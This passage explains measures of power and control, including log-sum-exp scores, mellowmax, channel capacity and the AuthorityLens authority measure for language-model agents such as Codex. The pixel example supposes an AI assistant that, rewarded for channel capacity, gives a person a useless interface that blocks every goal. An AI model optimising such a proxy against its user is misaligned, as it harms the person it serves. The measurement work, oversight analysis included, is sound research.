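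Ben-Akiva and Lerman give the log-sum-exp its usual interpretation. They propose measuring accessibility by the expected maximum utility a person gets from a situation. In their model, each option's utility has a part researchers can observe and a random part that differs from person to person. Each person picks the option with the highest total, and the score is the average of those highest totals. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), this average is the log-sum-exp plus a constant. The score also takes a maximum before a mean, and adding an option doesn't change anyone's utilities for the old ones.

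### What the log-sum-exp costs

The model gives every option its own independent random part, so duplicates also raise the score. Adding an identical copy of a single option worth 1 raises the score from 1 to 1.693. The maximum occupancy principle's score is also a log-sum-exp, so it rises when the hub gets a second door to the same room. In van Lieshout and Dalmeijer's formula, 28 separate routes of 15 minutes each would give a perceived travel time slightly below zero.

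Averaging the exponentials instead of adding them removes this credit. *Mellowmax*, an operator for reinforcement learning (training by reward) proposed in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), does this:

mm(x) = (1/ω) · ln[(1/n) · Σ e^(ωx)]

Here n is the number of options and ω plays the role of β. Any number of options worth 1 now scores 1. But dividing by n makes the score a mean again, so adding an option can lower it. With ω = 1, adding an option worth 0 to two worth 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.763. Anyone who uses mellowmax to measure power could easily confuse it with the log-sum-exp, though this drop is not a flaw in mellowmax as a learning rule.

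The choice between the log-sum-exp and the Boltzmann-weighted mean depends on whether the randomness represents unmeasured benefits or mistakes. A traveler who takes the slower route may like the view, a benefit that the timetable leaves out but the log-sum-exp includes. If the traveler misread the map, all they get is a longer journey, and the Boltzmann-weighted mean correctly describes their expected outcome.

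*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) analyzes the case where choices are random because people make mistakes. Removing someone's worst option always raises their expected welfare, because they might have chosen it by accident. Removing their best option lowers it, and removing one in between can do either. When people disagree about which option is worst, a planner who removes one may help some of them and harm others. A log-sum-exp would hide the harm from mistakes here, while a Boltzmann-weighted mean would count every removal of a bad option as a gain in power.

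### Sixteen bits of useless control

A measure can satisfy option inclusion and still be bad. Van Lieshout and Dalmeijer point out that a measure that scores everything zero never falls when someone adds an option, but it is useless. Channel capacity is a more serious example because it looks like a sensible measure of control.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that can give a person one of two interfaces. The first is a board of m on-off switches, which could be pixels on a screen. At each step, the person can flip one pixel or do nothing, and none of the person's goals has anything to do with the pixels. Over T steps there are (m + 1)ᵀ possible sequences of choices, each with its own sequence of patterns, so the capacity from actions to paths is

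T · log₂(m + 1)

The second interface lets the person attain any one of N goals. They can do so at any of the T steps, or never, which makes NT + 1 possible paths and a capacity of

log₂(NT + 1)

With T = 4, m = 15 and N = 3, the pixels have a capacity of 16 bits and the useful interface has 3.7. An assistant rewarded for capacity would choose the pixels, which leave the person unable to attain any goal. The gap in capacity grows without limit as the number of pixels or steps increases. A sum of capabilities correctly ranks the useful interface higher, because the person is certain to attain any of the three goals with it.

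The inclusion test can't detect this problem, because replacing one interface with the other isn't a pure addition, since the person gains the pixels but loses the goals. If the assistant offered both at once, capacity would be at least as high as with either alone, as the proof requires.

Capacity also doesn't depend on which control does what. Suppose a person has two possible goals and attains whichever one they pursue 90 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the controls and the person keeps using them in the old way, they never attain the goal they want. Yet the capacity is unchanged, and the path still carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal. The swap matters little if the person can learn the new controls, but if they can't, they have lost the ability to attain the goal they want.

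Scores can disagree even without useless pixels or swapped controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used 1,000 groups of 50 random one-step situations and compared how different scores ranked the situations in each group. In this simulation, capacity and individual power are both maximum-based scores that satisfy option inclusion. Their rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.58, meaning they ordered about 79 per cent of pairs of situations the same way.

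Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ranked situations by how much a person's behavior reveals about their goal. The top situation by this score was also the top by capacity in 57.8 per cent of groups, and by individual power in 41.8 per cent. When the top situations differed, the gap was often small. On average, the situation with the most individual power was at the 96th percentile for revealed information. Agreement declined in larger worlds. The correlation between capacity and revealed information fell from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

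### Counting only the strongest opportunity

A recent measure for agents built on language models combines two of the repairs. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a file of credentials. For each outcome, it looks for groups of participants that can bring it about but would fail if any member were removed. A participant may be the user, the AI assistant or a reviewer, who can be another AI model.

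For each outcome, a participant scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest such group it belongs to. Someone who can act alone scores 1, someone who needs one partner scores 1/2, and someone with no necessary part in any group scores 0. The participant's *Principal Authority* is the average over all 599 outcomes. In the mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that asks for approval, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user, so its score is

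(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

In full-access mode, it can bring about all 599 outcomes alone and scores 1. A measure based only on which outcomes the whole system can achieve would barely change, since the share of achievable outcomes rises only from 0.997 to 1.

Chen and colleagues prove that a participant's score can't fall when it gains opportunities and keeps the old ones, because a new group can only reduce the size of the smallest group or leave it unchanged. Averaging over opportunities would not give this guarantee. If a participant who needs one partner to reach an outcome also gains a way to reach it with two, its score would fall from 1/2 to 5/12, the average of 1/2 and 1/3, although it could still use the easier way. Averaging over outcomes doesn't cause this problem because the list of outcomes is fixed in advance.

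They also show that no other rule meets three requirements. A participant without opportunities must score 0, one whose only opportunities involve groups of k must score 1/k, and adding an opportunity must not change the score unless it needs fewer people than every existing one. The last requirement matters most because it makes extra routes irrelevant unless they need fewer people. The measure handles duplicates well, since creating a second assistant with the same permissions leaves the first one's score at 0.764.

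The guarantee doesn't cover options that someone else gains. When the assistant gets full access, it no longer needs the user's approval, and the user's score drops from 0.233 to 0. This drop is reasonable because the user has lost a veto, just as a company may lose market power when a rival gains an option.

Another measure in the same framework, *Authority Separation*, does have the problem of a growing list. It is the average number of participants needed for an outcome, counting only outcomes that the system can achieve. Suppose a system can achieve one outcome, which takes one participant, so the average is 1. If the system gains a second outcome that takes three participants, the average rises to 2. The system then looks more restrained, although it can do everything it could before and one thing more. Chen and colleagues advise reading this average together with the share of outcomes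 the system can achieve, so that readers can see that the system has gained an outcome.

### When the estimate falls and the true score does not

Researchers often have to estimate a maximum-based score, and the estimate can fall even though the true score cannot.

An incomplete search is one reason an estimate can fall when options are added. It lowered the sampled estimate of empowerment when the builder added the closet, and a search for the best policy can miss one it found before the addition. Audits can also miss options. Chen and colleagues note that if they missed a way to bring about an outcome, the system can do more than they reported. Individual participants' scores could be too high or too low, since a newly found route might make a reviewer unnecessary.

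Keeping the best old policy as a candidate in the new search prevents this kind of fall, because that policy earns as much after a pure addition as it did before. But the estimate then depends on the history of the search. Two identical buildings could get different scores because a program found a good route in one of them before the builder added a door.

Learned estimates of information can also fall. Many methods train a *decoder*, a model that looks at what happened and guesses which action the agent took. If q is the probability that the decoder gives to the true action, then

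information ≥ (entropy of the action) + (mean of log₂ q)

Any decoder gives a valid lower bound on the information, but a poor decoder's bound can be far below the true value. Suppose an agent takes two actions equally often, each with its own result, so the true information is 1 bit. A well-trained decoder that always gives the true action a probability of 0.99 puts the bound at 0.986 bits. The agent then gains a third action with its own result and uses all three equally often, which raises the true information to 1.585 bits. If the decoder has had little training since the change and always gives the true action a probability of 0.6, the bound drops to 0.848 bits, though more training could raise it again.

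The agent's policy may also be out of date. Ji and colleagues note that most practical methods estimate effective empowerment. A policy trained before a door was added can therefore lower the estimate if it handles the door badly.

Song and colleagues' estimate also averages over the states that the agent visits, so its weights change whenever the agent divides its time among states differently. If an agent used to spend all its time in states that score 2 bits and now spends half of it in a closet that scores 0, the average drops to 1 bit, even if every old state still scores 2.

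A researcher can tell an estimation error from a flaw in the measure by blocking the added action and estimating the score again from the same state. Blocking the action leaves the agent with only its original options, so a true maximum-based score can't be higher than when the action is available. If the estimate is clearly higher with the action blocked, the search, the decoder or the policy needs more work. If both estimates are reliable lower bounds, the researcher can report the higher one, but if they are noisy, always reporting the higher one tends to exaggerate the agent's power.
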